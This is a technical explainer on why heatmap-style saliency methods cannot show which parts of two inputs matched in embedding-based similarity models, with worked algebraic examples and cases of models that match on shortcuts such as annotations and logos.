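# Why first-order saliency fails for similarity and embedding models

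## Similarity models and the heatmaps used to explain them

A similarity model is a neural network that takes two inputs, such as two photographs or a photograph and a caption, and returns a score for how alike they are. Image search, face recognition and document retrieval all use these scores. To find out why a model gave a pair a high score, people often use a saliency map, a heatmap laid over an input that shows the influential parts in a stronger colour. Researchers developed most saliency methods for classifiers, which take one input at a time, and the methods work less well on pairs than they appear to. A heatmap of each photograph can show that a face and a hat affected the score, but not whether the face in one photograph matched the face in the other.

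### Embeddings and similarity scores

A similarity model usually compares embeddings of its inputs rather than the inputs themselves. A network called the encoder turns each input x into its embedding φ(x), a list of numbers. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li et al., 2026) describes this process in a current Google model that accepts text, images, audio and video. The model converts the input into a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text, picture or sound, and a transformer computes one vector per token, taking the other tokens into account. The model then averages these vectors, and a final linear layer maps the average to 3,072 numbers. After the averaging, no coordinate of the embedding belongs to a particular place in the input. This is a large part of why tracing a score back to a picture or a page requires a separate method.

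The simplest way to compare two embeddings a and b is the dot product a·b: multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Cosine similarity divides that by the lengths of both vectors,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

so that only the angle between them counts. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) has a small example with vectors that its authors picked by hand. Let "cancer therapy" be (1, 0), "tumor treatment" (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" (0, 1). The cosine of the first phrase with "tumor treatment" is 0.8, and with "weather forecast" it is 0. If the vector for "tumor treatment" becomes five times as long, the cosine stays at 0.8, while the dot product goes from 0.8 to 4.

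According to *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026), the choice of whether vector length should affect a similarity score is mostly a matter of habit. CLIP, a widely used family of image–text models, scores pairs by cosine similarity. The text retriever DPR uses the dot product, and Prototypical Networks, a method for classifying from few examples, use Euclidean distance. In a dot-product search, the length of a document's vector can change the ranking, but the length of the query's vector can't, because it multiplies every score equally.

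Euclidean distance looks like a different kind of measure and often isn't. Expanding the square gives ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b, and if both vectors have length one this becomes

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

In the example above, the squared distance between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, which matches 2 − 2 × 0.8. As a result, a nearest-neighbour search on unit vectors returns the same neighbours with either measure (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*). A difficulty in explaining a dot product therefore also applies to distance-based models.

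### Siamese networks, dual encoders and metric learning

A Siamese network applies one encoder to both inputs and scores the pair by comparing their embeddings. Sentence-BERT, a text model, works this way. A dual encoder has a separate encoder for each kind of input, as CLIP does for images and captions. Both designs process the inputs separately until the final comparison, so a search company can embed its whole collection once, store the vectors, and answer each new query with one encoder run and a fast lookup. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, count this among the main reasons for using dual encoders in retrieval. Cross-encoders lack this advantage because they process the two inputs together.

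Metric learning trains an encoder to put inputs that belong together close to each other, and it can be used with either design. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained the face-recognition system FaceNet on triplets, each with two pictures of one person and one of somebody else. The loss penalised the network unless the squared distance between the matching pair was at least 0.2 smaller than the squared distance from one of that pair to the third picture. Newer models mostly use a contrastive loss over a whole batch. Gemini Embedding 2, for instance, is trained to give each query a high cosine similarity with its own target and a low one with the targets of other queries in the batch.

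FaceNet also turns the score into a decision by applying a threshold. Its embeddings have length one, so squared distances run from 0 to 4, and two pictures count as the same person if the squared distance between their embeddings is below the threshold. In one set of photographs that varied in pose and lighting, a threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly. By the formula above, that is a cosine of 0.45, so the two embeddings did not have to be close to parallel. Face verification is still an active industry, and the US standards institute NIST keeps testing new algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* ranks them by false non-match rate, the share of genuine pairs that an algorithm rejects.

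Image retrieval systems use the similarity score to rank results. Google says its Lens service compares objects in the user's picture with other images and ranks those images by similarity and relevance. Text search ranks passages in the same way. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from documents fetched by a search step. This retrieval relies predominantly on cosine similarity or closely related measures, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). A wrong match can end up in the answer, and the reader may never see the score.

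### What a heatmap shows for a classifier

An image classifier might output a score for "dog". A saliency map gives each pixel or patch a number for its contribution to that score, and software overlays the numbers on the image as a heatmap. Methods define this number in different ways.

The gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, so it measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in that pixel. Gradient × Input multiplies this derivative by the pixel's value to give a rough estimate of the pixel's contribution. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network to the input features, splitting it at each layer according to fixed rules.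 Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by that channel's averaged gradient and adds the channels up into a low-resolution map. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the change in the score when that feature is added to those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

These numbers can disagree for the same picture, and none of them is the definitive measure of a pixel's importance. A region can have a small gradient but a large Shapley value if the score has levelled off, because tiny changes to the region barely affect the score while removing it changes the score a lot. For a classifier, though, all the methods explain the same kind of quantity, a score that depends on one picture.

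### Two questions about a match

A similarity score depends on two images, but methods for explaining classifiers expect one. The usual solution is to hold one image fixed, so that the score depends only on the other and any of these methods can be applied. In *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) apply Shapley values to image search this way, masking parts of a retrieved image while keeping the query fixed. Swapping the roles gives a heatmap of the query.

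Such maps are still common. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) presents gradient maps of the cosine similarity between an image and a text, where each pixel's value is how much a small change to that pixel would alter the similarity. *InfoCIR* (2026), a system for searching images with a picture and a text prompt together, overlays a heatmap adapted from Grad-CAM on the query image or any result and links the highlighted regions to influential words in the prompt.

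Someone looking at a match between two pictures may want to know which parts of one picture mattered for the score, and also which part of it matched which part of the other. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate the difference with two photographs of people playing with dogs in different arrangements. A heatmap can highlight the people and the dogs in both, but it doesn't show that the dog on the left of one photograph corresponds to the dog on the right of the other, or that the people are a separate reason for the match.

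Hamilton and colleagues distinguish first-order explanations, which are heatmaps of the parts that contributed to the similarity, from second-order explanations, which show which parts of the query correspond to which parts of the result. In practice, a first-order explanation is a per-input map, with one score for each region or feature of a single input. A second-order explanation is a pair matrix, with one score for each pair of features, one from each input. The pair matrix is much larger. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a version of CLIP that divides the image into 196 patches, paired with a 30-token caption. Per-input maps of the image and caption contain 226 scores in total. A pair matrix of patches against tokens contains 5,880, or 25,425 if it also includes pairs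 within the image and within the caption, as the paper's method can.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that first-order methods "do not suffice" for similarity models, because the score multiplies the two embeddings together and so depends on features of both inputs jointly. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) goes further and calls integrated gradients "not applicable" to dual encoders. That is too strong if it means that the calculation breaks down. With one input held fixed, the score is an ordinary scalar function of the other, and integrated gradients can divide up its change from the reference input. The better-founded objection is that the resulting list of scores covers the features of only one input, so it has no entry for a pair of features,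 one from each input.

### Why it matters which part matched which

The most practical reason to care about pairs is to find shortcuts, where a model gets the right answer from a cue that nobody intended it to use. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading the questioner's face and failed when it couldn't see one. Similarity models can take shortcuts in many ways. For example, they can score two scans as alike because both have a black border, or two product photos because both show the same caption or table.

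*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes several real cases. In one, PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, scored pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar. Kauffmann and colleagues examined why using BiLRP, an extension of relevance propagation to pairs of features introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020). In the two example pairs shown in the 2024 paper, the similarity came from text-like annotations that appeared in both images. The patients shared a diagnosis, so the score was right, but the lungs contributed little to it.

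The problem carried over to a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings. Its class-balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall, but the test data came from two collections, and the classifier got every scan right in the one that contained no COVID-19 cases. On the other, more varied collection, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it flagged 40% of the COVID-negative scans as positive.

General-purpose models behaved similarly. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every truck picture, so that it no longer helped distinguish the types of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. On photographs of fish, CLIP and two image-only models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people in the picture and largely ignored the fish. On only the photographs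 that contained people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins. These drops are moderate, but they are much stronger evidence than a few striking heatmaps because they were measured by changing the data and testing again.

A per-input map might well have revealed the problem with the annotated X-rays, because an alert radiologist would have been suspicious if the map of one scan had highlighted the lettering. That may be enough for a cue that should not affect the score at all. Two maps that each highlight both the lungs and the lettering are harder to interpret. The model may have matched mostly lungs to lungs, with the lettering adding little, or mostly lettering to lettering. A hospital would want to know which before relying on the score, but the maps look the same in both cases if the totals for each region are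 equal.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on this subject use "baseline" for two unrelated things, sometimes within a few pages. Baniecki and colleagues use it for what replaces a masked patch or word. Moeller and colleagues call the same sort of thing a reference input, and they use a black image and a row of padding tokens, the filler symbols that a text model receives where there are no words. Hamilton and colleagues call it a "background". Reference input is the clearest of these names because it covers any blank, blurred or background input from which an explanation measures change.

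Eberle and colleagues, however, use "baseline" to mean a competing method. They test BiLRP against Hessian × Product, a simpler pair matrix whose entries multiply two features by the mixed second derivative of the score with respect to them. "Comparison method" is a less ambiguous name for this, or for a random map used for the same purpose. Changing the reference input can change the heatmap itself, whereas changing the comparison method changes only how good the heatmap looks relative to others.

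## Why a dot product is a sum over pairs of features

Each coordinate of an embedding combines many features of an input, so the score, a dot product of two embeddings, expands into a sum of terms that each multiply a feature of one input by a feature of the other. The algebra is simple for a linear encoder, and much of it carries over to neural networks.

### A linear encoder

Eberle and colleagues start with an encoder that only multiplies its input by a matrix, φ(x) = Wx. Write Wᵢ for column i of the matrix, which is what feature i adds to the embedding per unit of its value. The embedding of x is then the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ, the embedding of x′ is the sum of all the x′ⱼWⱼ, and their dot product is

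y(x, x′) = Wx · Wx′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ.

Each term pairs one feature of x with one feature of x′. The model's weights determine the factor Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is large when the two features move the embedding in the same direction. The other factor, xᵢx′ⱼ, comes from the inputs and is zero unless both features are present. The terms form the pair matrix, with a row for each feature of x and a column for each feature of x′.

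For example, let W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (1, 1), and compare x = (2, 1) with x′ = (1, 3). The embeddings are (3, 1) and (4, 3), so the score is 15. The first row of the pair matrix is 2 and 6, and the second is 1 and 6, which add up to 15. The 6 in the first row comes from feature 1 of x and feature 2 of x′, so two different features can raise the score together.

The row sum for feature 1 of x is 8, but it depends on x′, so it isn't a share of the score that belongs to the feature alone. If x′ were (1, 0), the same feature with the same value would have a row sum of 2.

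### An additive score, for contrast

Suppose a photo agency scores a pair of pictures by adding a sharpness rating for one to a sharpness rating for the other. Each region's share of the score is the same whatever the other picture contains, so two heatmaps, one for each picture, would explain the score completely. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, show that for any additive function, integrated gradients gives each feature the change in its own term from the reference input, and the second-order score of every pair of different features is zero.

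Their standard example of the opposite case is the function 3x₁x₂, whose sensitivity to x₁ is 3x₂. For a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 1.5, the same scores it gives for the additive function 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. But if x₂ then drops to zero, the product falls from 3 to 0, while the additive function falls only to 1.5. Butler and colleagues therefore say that nobody can detect an interaction from first-order scores alone.

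MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris add that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is in effect assuming they are zero. This assumption can lead to getting even the sign of an effect wrong. Their example is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output if the other input is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1.

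### From a matrix to a neural network

Eberle and colleagues extend the linear result to encoders whose output scales with their input, so that φ(tx) = tφ(x) for every positive number t. Networks of weighted sums and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, have this property if their layers have no biases (added constants). Max pooling and average pooling preserve it.

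The argument uses a Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function from its value and derivatives at some chosen point. Eberle and colleagues choose (εx, εx′), the same two inputs dimmed almost to zero, and work out the terms there:

- The zero-order term is the score at that point. Both embeddings shrink by the factor ε, so the score is ε²y(x, x′), which goes to zero.
- The first-order term for feature i of x contains the sum over embedding coordinates m of ∂φₘ/∂xᵢ times φₘ(εx′). The slope ∂φₘ/∂xᵢ doesn't shrink, because a function that scales with its input has the same slope all along the line towards zero. But φₘ(εx′) does shrink, so the term goes to zero. The same holds for the features of x′.
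- The second-order term for feature i of x and feature j of x′ contains a slope from each encoder and no embedding value. Neither slope shrinks, so this term survives.

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its curvature within a piece is zero, and no terms remain for pairs of features within the same input. The surviving terms form the Hessian × Product matrix,

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ x′ⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ = Σₘ (xᵢ ∂φₘ/∂xᵢ)(x′ⱼ ∂φₘ/∂x′ⱼ).

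An entry is nonzero only if both features are present and the model responds to them jointly. The entries add up exactly to the score because, by Euler's theorem for functions that scale with their input, the sum of xᵢ ∂φₘ/∂xᵢ over all features is φₘ(x). So φ(x) = J(x)x, where J(x) is the network's matrix of partial derivatives at x. Replacing the two copies of W with J(x) and J(x′) gives the linear formula again, except that the weights on the pairs now depend on the inputs.

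For an encoder with a single output, φ(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the inputs x = (3, 1) and x′ = (2, 1) have embeddings 2 and 1, so their score is 2. The pair matrix has rows (6, −3) and (−2, 1), and its entries also sum to 2. A modest score can therefore result from large positive and negative entries that cancel.

An ordinary Gradient × Input heatmap still shows attributions when the first-order terms vanish, because the method takes its derivative at the real pair, where the partner's embedding is not close to zero. Its values are the row sums of this matrix.

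The matrix can be computed from the second form of the formula by running Gradient × Input once per embedding coordinate on each input, then multiplying and adding the results. For 128 × 128-pixel images, the network layer that Eberle and colleagues explained has 8,192 outputs, which would require 16,384 runs for a pair of images. They randomly projected the outputs onto 100 dimensions before computing their own explanations, which have the same structure. The matrix still has about 268 million entries, one for each pair of pixel positions. Adding up the entries within 8 × 8 blocks of pixels leaves 256 regions per image and 65,536 pairs, without changing the total.

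### Three partners with the same heatmaps

Pooling gives a simpler version of the same result, with image regions as the features. A convolutional network produces one vector for each cell of a grid laid over the image, and sum pooling adds these vectors to get the embedding. As Babenko and Lempitsky (2015), in *Aggregating Deep Convolutional Features for Image Retrieval*, point out, the dot product of two such embeddings is the sum of the dot products of all pairs of regions:

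(Σᵢ aᵢ) · (Σⱼ bⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ.

Average pooling only divides this sum by the number of regions in each input. A linear layer after the pooling, like the one in Gemini Embedding 2, changes the individual products, but the result is still a sum over pairs.

*Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) applies the same expansion to only one of the two images. Its heatmap gives region i of the first image the score aᵢ · (Σⱼ bⱼ), up to a normalising factor. These scores add up to the similarity, but each one is computed after the second image's regions have been summed into a single vector.

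Let image A have two regions, left and right, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and compare it with three partners.

| Partner | Left region | Right region | Pair matrix, row by row | Score with A | Score after deleting both left regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, 1 / 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

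Every image has the pooled vector (1, 1), so A's similarity to each of B, C and D is 2. Each region also scores 1 in every heatmap, whichever partner A is compared with. But the pair matrices differ. With B, left matches left and right matches right. With C, the matches are swapped, and with D, every region of A matches every region of D equally. The scores in each heatmap add up to the whole similarity of 2, so adding A's map to its partner's would count the similarity twice.

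A better first-order method would not help with the map of A. The score depends on A's partner only through the partner's embedding, and B, C and D have the same embedding, so the score is the same function of A in all three cases. Any method that explains the score as a function of A alone, including gradients and Shapley values, must therefore return the same map for all three.

The network pools first and multiplies afterwards, so it never compares regions, and the pair matrix is only a way of rewriting the result. Its entries still predict what happens when regions are deleted. Deleting the left region of A lowers the score by 1 with any of the partners, and so does deleting the left region of the partner. Deleting both lowers it by 1 with B, by 2 with C and by 1.5 with D. MacLeod and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison as a test for interactions that takes little compute. If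 the joint drop differs from the sum of the separate drops, the parts interact. Here the joint drop falls short of that sum by 1, 0 and 0.5, which is exactly the left–left entry of each matrix.

Simon, Gao and colleagues (2017) raise the same problem for bird recognition in *Generalized orderless pooling performs implicit salient matching*: a system may compare a highlighted head with unrelated areas of other images. They rewrote a classifier's score as a weighted sum of similarities to training images, then grouped the region pairs by body part, using squared dot products. In VGG16, pairs of head regions contributed about 25% of the total on average. In the smaller VGG-M, pairs of background regions contributed most. A row sum for the head would have combined its matches to other heads with its matches to other body parts and background.

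A large entry in the pair matrix doesn't always mean a close match either. Simon and colleagues note that the dot product of two region vectors is high when the vectors are close together and also when they are long. Two long vectors at a wide angle can therefore produce a larger entry than two short ones that point the same way. Length does carry information, though. When Babenko and Lempitsky built image embeddings from only the longest 1% of region vectors, mean average precision on a set of Oxford buildings was 0.34, against 0.09 for a random 1%.

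### How much the heatmaps leave open

The matrices B, C and D above all have rows (t, 1 − t) and (1 − t, t), with t = 1, t = 0 and t = 0.5 respectively. Every matrix of this form has row and column sums of 1. The two heatmaps determine the matrix except for the value of t.

Larger grids leave much more of the pair matrix undetermined. Two 7 × 7 grids have 49 regions each and 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs. The heatmaps give 49 row sums and 49 column sums, but both sets must add up to the same score, so only 97 of these 98 numbers are independent. The remaining 2,304 dimensions of the pair matrix (96%) are free. De Loera and Kim (2013) give the general rule in *Combinatorics and Geometry of Transportation Polytopes* that the row and column sums of a table with p rows and q columns fix p + q − 1 dimensions and leave (p − 1)(q − 1) free. For the 196 image patches and 30 caption tokens mentioned earlier,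 225 dimensions are fixed and 5,655 are free.

Statisticians face the same problem when an agency wants to publish a table's totals but keep its entries confidential. De Loera and Kim describe the question of what a data thief could work out from those totals. Usually the thief can't recover the table. Likewise, if all 49 regions in each image have a score of 1, the heatmaps are consistent with every one-to-one matching of regions, of which there are 49!, or about 6 × 10⁶².

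There are exceptions. If no entry can be negative, an entry can't exceed its row sum or column sum, so a row that sums to zero must contain only zeros. A map with a single nonzero region then determines the whole matrix. But similarity models often have negative entries. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) found in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* that 38% of the token-pair scores at layer 11 of one sentence model were negative. When entries can be negative, a row that sums to zero may contain a strong match and an equally strong mismatch that cancel out.

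The count includes all possible tables, but real networks probably produce more regular ones, so a guess about which highlighted regions matched may well be right. Such a guess relies on an assumption about the model as well as the pictures.

### When only pairs matter

Moeller and colleagues write that the predictions of dual encoders depend on interactions between features rather than on individual features. This is always true when the features are embedding coordinates and the score is a dot product. When the features are pixels, patches or words, it is exactly true only for a restricted class of models, which doesn't include ordinary CLIP models, which use cosine similarity.

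Biases are the simplest exception. Adding a bias of 1 to the small encoder above makes it max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1). The embeddings become 3 and 2 and the score becomes 6, but the Hessian × Product entries still add up to 2. Of the missing 4, 2 comes from the features of x multiplied by the bias in the other embedding, 1 comes from the features of x′ multiplied in the same way, and 1 comes from the product of the two biases. The first two amounts are main effects, which a per-input map can represent.

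Cosine similarity causes a different problem because it divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, which also depend on the features. Stylianou and colleagues divide every entry of the pair matrix by these lengths for their heatmaps, so the entries add up to the cosine. But an entry doesn't show how much the cosine would fall if a region were deleted. The cosine of A and B is 1, and each region of A has a share of 0.5, yet deleting one of them leaves a cosine of 0.71 rather than 0.5, because this also shortens A's embedding. The Taylor argument fails as well, because dimming both inputs doesn't change the angle between their embeddings, so the zero-order term never vanishes.

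The choice of reference input matters even for a pure product. Take the function xy at x = y = 3. Measured from zero, the whole value of 9 is interaction. Measured from x = y = 1, it splits into a constant of 1, a main effect of 2 for each input, and an interaction of 4. Moeller and colleagues' pair matrix for CLIP runs into the same issue. Apart from numerical error, for inputs a and b with reference inputs r and s, its entries add up to

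f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s),

which is close to the actual score f(a, b) only if the three terms with a reference input are close to zero. Möller and colleagues had earlier enforced this by shifting all embeddings so that the reference input lands on the zero vector. Cosine similarity is undefined there, so they also switched to a dot product. Both changes alter the model, which then needs fine-tuning. Their best adjusted model reached a rank correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, when they scored it by cosine, against 87.6 for its standard version.

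Baniecki and colleagues leave the model unchanged and account for the extra terms. They randomly mask an image and caption many times, then approximate the model's cosine scores as the sum of a constant, a term for each patch or token, and a term for every pair of these. They also prove that adding p times the sum of a token's pair terms to its own term gives an ordinary heatmap, where p is the probability that a token stays unmasked. The pair terms can't be recovered from the heatmap, because many different sets of them give the same one.

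## What gradient and relevance maps compute for a similarity score

For a dot product, most standard heatmap methods return the row sums of a pair matrix, or half of those sums. For cosine similarity, some return maps that sum to zero or are blank.

We can check most of this by hand with the linear encoder from the previous section. It maps x = (2, 1) and x′ = (1, 3) to the embeddings (3, 1) and (4, 3). The score is 15, and the pair matrix has rows (2, 6) and (1, 6).

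### The plain gradient

With x′ fixed, the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to x as

J(x)ᵀφ(x′),

where J(x) is again the encoder's matrix of partial derivatives at x. The partner contributes a single vector, φ(x′), in which the network has already mixed all the partner's features together. No term in the formula belongs to one feature of x′.

In the example the gradient is (4, 7), so a small increase in feature 2 of x raises the score by seven times as much. A linear encoder has the same slope everywhere, so the gradient would be (4, 7) for any x, even one without feature 2. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient depends on x only through which units x switches on. A plain gradient map therefore shows how sensitive the score is to each feature, given this partner. It doesn't divide the score among the features, so its entries need not add up to 15.

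### Gradient × Input returns row sums

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives (8, 7), and these are the row sums 2 + 6 and 1 + 6. The same holds for any ReLU encoder without biases. To see this, add up row i of the Hessian × Product matrix over all features j of the partner:

Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ = Σₘ (xᵢ ∂φₘ/∂xᵢ)(Σⱼ x′ⱼ ∂φₘ/∂x′ⱼ) = Σₘ (xᵢ ∂φₘ/∂xᵢ) φₘ(x′).

The last step applies Euler's theorem again and gives xᵢ times entry i of J(x)ᵀφ(x′), which is Gradient × Input. The inner sum reduces all the partner's features to one number per embedding coordinate, so the heatmap can't show which features match.

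Swapping the roles gives the partner's map, (3, 12), which holds the column sums. Each map adds up to 15, so together they add up to 30, twice the score. Each map is correct by itself, since 8 of the 15 points involve feature 1 of x and 12 involve feature 2 of x′. But 6 points are counted in both the 8 and the 12, because they come from the pair that these two features form. We also can't use the totals to tell whether an image or its caption contributed more to a match, since each side always gets the full score.

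A dot product is a mild case of this overcounting. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) works through the function x₁ + x₁x₂². At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the function equals 5, and the interaction term x₁x₂² contributes 4 of that. Gradient × Input assigns 5 to x₁ and 8 to x₂, so it counts the interaction three times, once for x₁ and twice for x₂, which is squared.

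Biases break the exact identity. In the earlier example of max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1) with the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1), the Gradient × Input map of the first input is (6, −2). This is the row sums, 3 and −1, plus the same amounts again, which come from the partner's bias and so are main effects. Requiring a network to have no biases isn't prohibitive, though. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) removed the biases from a range of ordinary networks and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little.

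### Relevance propagation returns row sums of another matrix

Relevance propagation (LRP) treats a dot product with x′ fixed as one more linear layer on top of the encoder, with weights φₘ(x′). It therefore assigns embedding coordinate m a relevance of φₘ(x)φₘ(x′), which is that coordinate's term in the dot product, and distributes this relevance over the features of x.

Let rᵢₘ be the amount that feature i would receive if LRP explained φₘ(x) alone. The rules split whatever arrives at a unit in fixed proportions, so starting from φₘ(x)φₘ(x′) just multiplies each rᵢₘ by φₘ(x′). The finished map has the entries

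Σₘ rᵢₘ φₘ(x′).

BiLRP, the version of LRP for pairs, runs LRP on every coordinate of both embeddings and combines the results into a matrix with entries Σₘ rᵢₘ r′ⱼₘ. Without biases, LRP conserves relevance, so the r′ⱼₘ for coordinate m sum over j to φₘ(x′). Row i of the BiLRP matrix therefore sums to entry i of the LRP map.

This matrix need not be Hessian × Product. Eberle and colleagues use a rule with a setting γ that gives extra weight to positive connections. At γ = 0 the method reduces to Gradient × Input for a single map and to Hessian × Product for a pair. Larger values change both. For the encoder max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1), whose score is 2:

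| Setting | Pair matrix, row by row | Map of the first input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 6, −3 / −2, 1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| γ = 2 | 2.7, −0.45 / −0.3, 0.05 | 2.25, −0.25 | 2 |

A γ of 2 makes the effect easy to see, though it is far above the values of 0 to 0.5 that Eberle and colleagues used on the image network VGG-16. The large entries that cancelled each other have shrunk and the map looks cleaner, but it is still a list of row sums.

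### Fixing the partner or varying both inputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, suggests starting the method's straight-line path from a black image for vision models and from an all-zero embedding vector for text. For a similarity score, the result depends on whether the other input in the pair is held fixed or also varies along the path.

Hesse and colleagues prove a rule that covers both cases. If multiplying the input by t multiplies the output by tᵏ, then integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals Gradient × Input divided by k. A dot product of two bias-free ReLU embeddings has k = 1 when x′ stays fixed, so integrated gradients gives the full row sums, (8, 7) in the linear example. When both inputs grow from zero together, k = 2, and the maps become (4, 3.5) for x and (1.5, 6) for x′. Each map sums to 7.5, so together they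 give 15, which removes the double counting. But this only halves every entry, so software that scales each heatmap to its own maximum will draw the same pictures as before.

Shapley values give the same numbers in this example. When the partner is fixed, a linear encoder's score is additive in the features of x, so each feature's Shapley value is its row sum. Hamilton and colleagues similarly prove that, under average pooling, an image region's Shapley value is the dot product of its change from the background with the partner's pooled vector, divided by the number of regions. When both inputs vary, each entry of the pair matrix is a product of two features, and the Shapley value divides it equally between them.

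The two methods agree here because each feature appears only once in the product. Integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, whereas Shapley values do not depend on the exponents (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023, *Distributing Synergy Functions*). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the example of one feature raised to the hundredth power and multiplied by another. Shapley values split the result evenly, while integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of it to the first feature.

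A nonlinear encoder can also make the split between the two inputs uneven. For the encoder max(0, x₁ − x₂) with the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1), integrated gradients still gives each input exactly half of the score of 2, but Shapley values computed over all four features give the first input 1.17 and the second 0.83. The Shapley values differ because part of the interaction now involves three features at once, and the input that supplies two of them gets two thirds of that part, so the difference doesn't mean that the first input mattered more in any useful sense.

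Integrated gradients also has a row-sum identity. Butler and colleagues apply the method twice to score pairs of features, and show that each row of the resulting matrix sums to the ordinary first-order score. For their function 3x₁x₂, taken from (0, 0) to (1, 1), all four entries are 0.75, so each row sums to 1.5. Baniecki and colleagues call the nonzero diagonal entries, where a feature pairs with itself, leakage, because they assign part of a pure interaction to individual features. Their method holds one feature fixed while varying the other, and returns rows (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), which have the same sums. So a pair matrix can have the right row sums and still describe the interaction poorly.

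### Cosine maps that add up to zero

For two embeddings a and b, the gradient of the cosine with respect to a is

(1/‖a‖)(b̂ − cos(a, b) â),

where â and b̂ are the two vectors scaled to length one. The bracket takes the partner's direction and removes the part that a already shares, so what remains is at right angles to a. Feng and Watanabe draw the same contrast for training: a dot-product gradient can change both the length and the direction of an embedding, while a cosine gradient lies in the plane that touches the sphere of constant length.

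For cosine similarity, the entries of a Gradient × Input map sum to zero if the encoder is a ReLU network without biases. In such an encoder J(x)x = φ(x), so the sum equals the dot product of the embedding with the similarity's gradient with respect to that embedding, which is zero. Multiplying every pixel by the same positive factor doesn't change the angle between the embeddings, so the pixels' contributions to the change in similarity must cancel.

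In the linear example, the cosine is 15 / (5√10) = 0.949. The gradient with respect to the embedding (3, 1) is (−0.032, 0.095), and the map of x is (−0.063, 0.063). A reader would see one feature counting towards the match and another counting equally against it, even though the two embeddings are almost parallel.

The signs do indicate the direction of each feature's effect. Deleting feature 1 raises the cosine to 0.990, because the rest of x is closer to the partner's direction, and deleting feature 2 lowers it to 0.8. But the map doesn't explain why the score is 0.949 rather than 0.2, since its values would sum to zero in either case.

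Integrated gradients from black has the same problem. Its scores sum to the change in the output along the path, but for a bias-free encoder the cosine stays constant as the image dims and is undefined at black. If the path starts from a copy of the image at 1% brightness, each score is the Gradient × Input value multiplied by ln 100, or about 4.6. The scores grow without limit as the starting image gets darker, but they still sum to zero. Other reference inputs avoid this, but the map then depends on which one the user picks.

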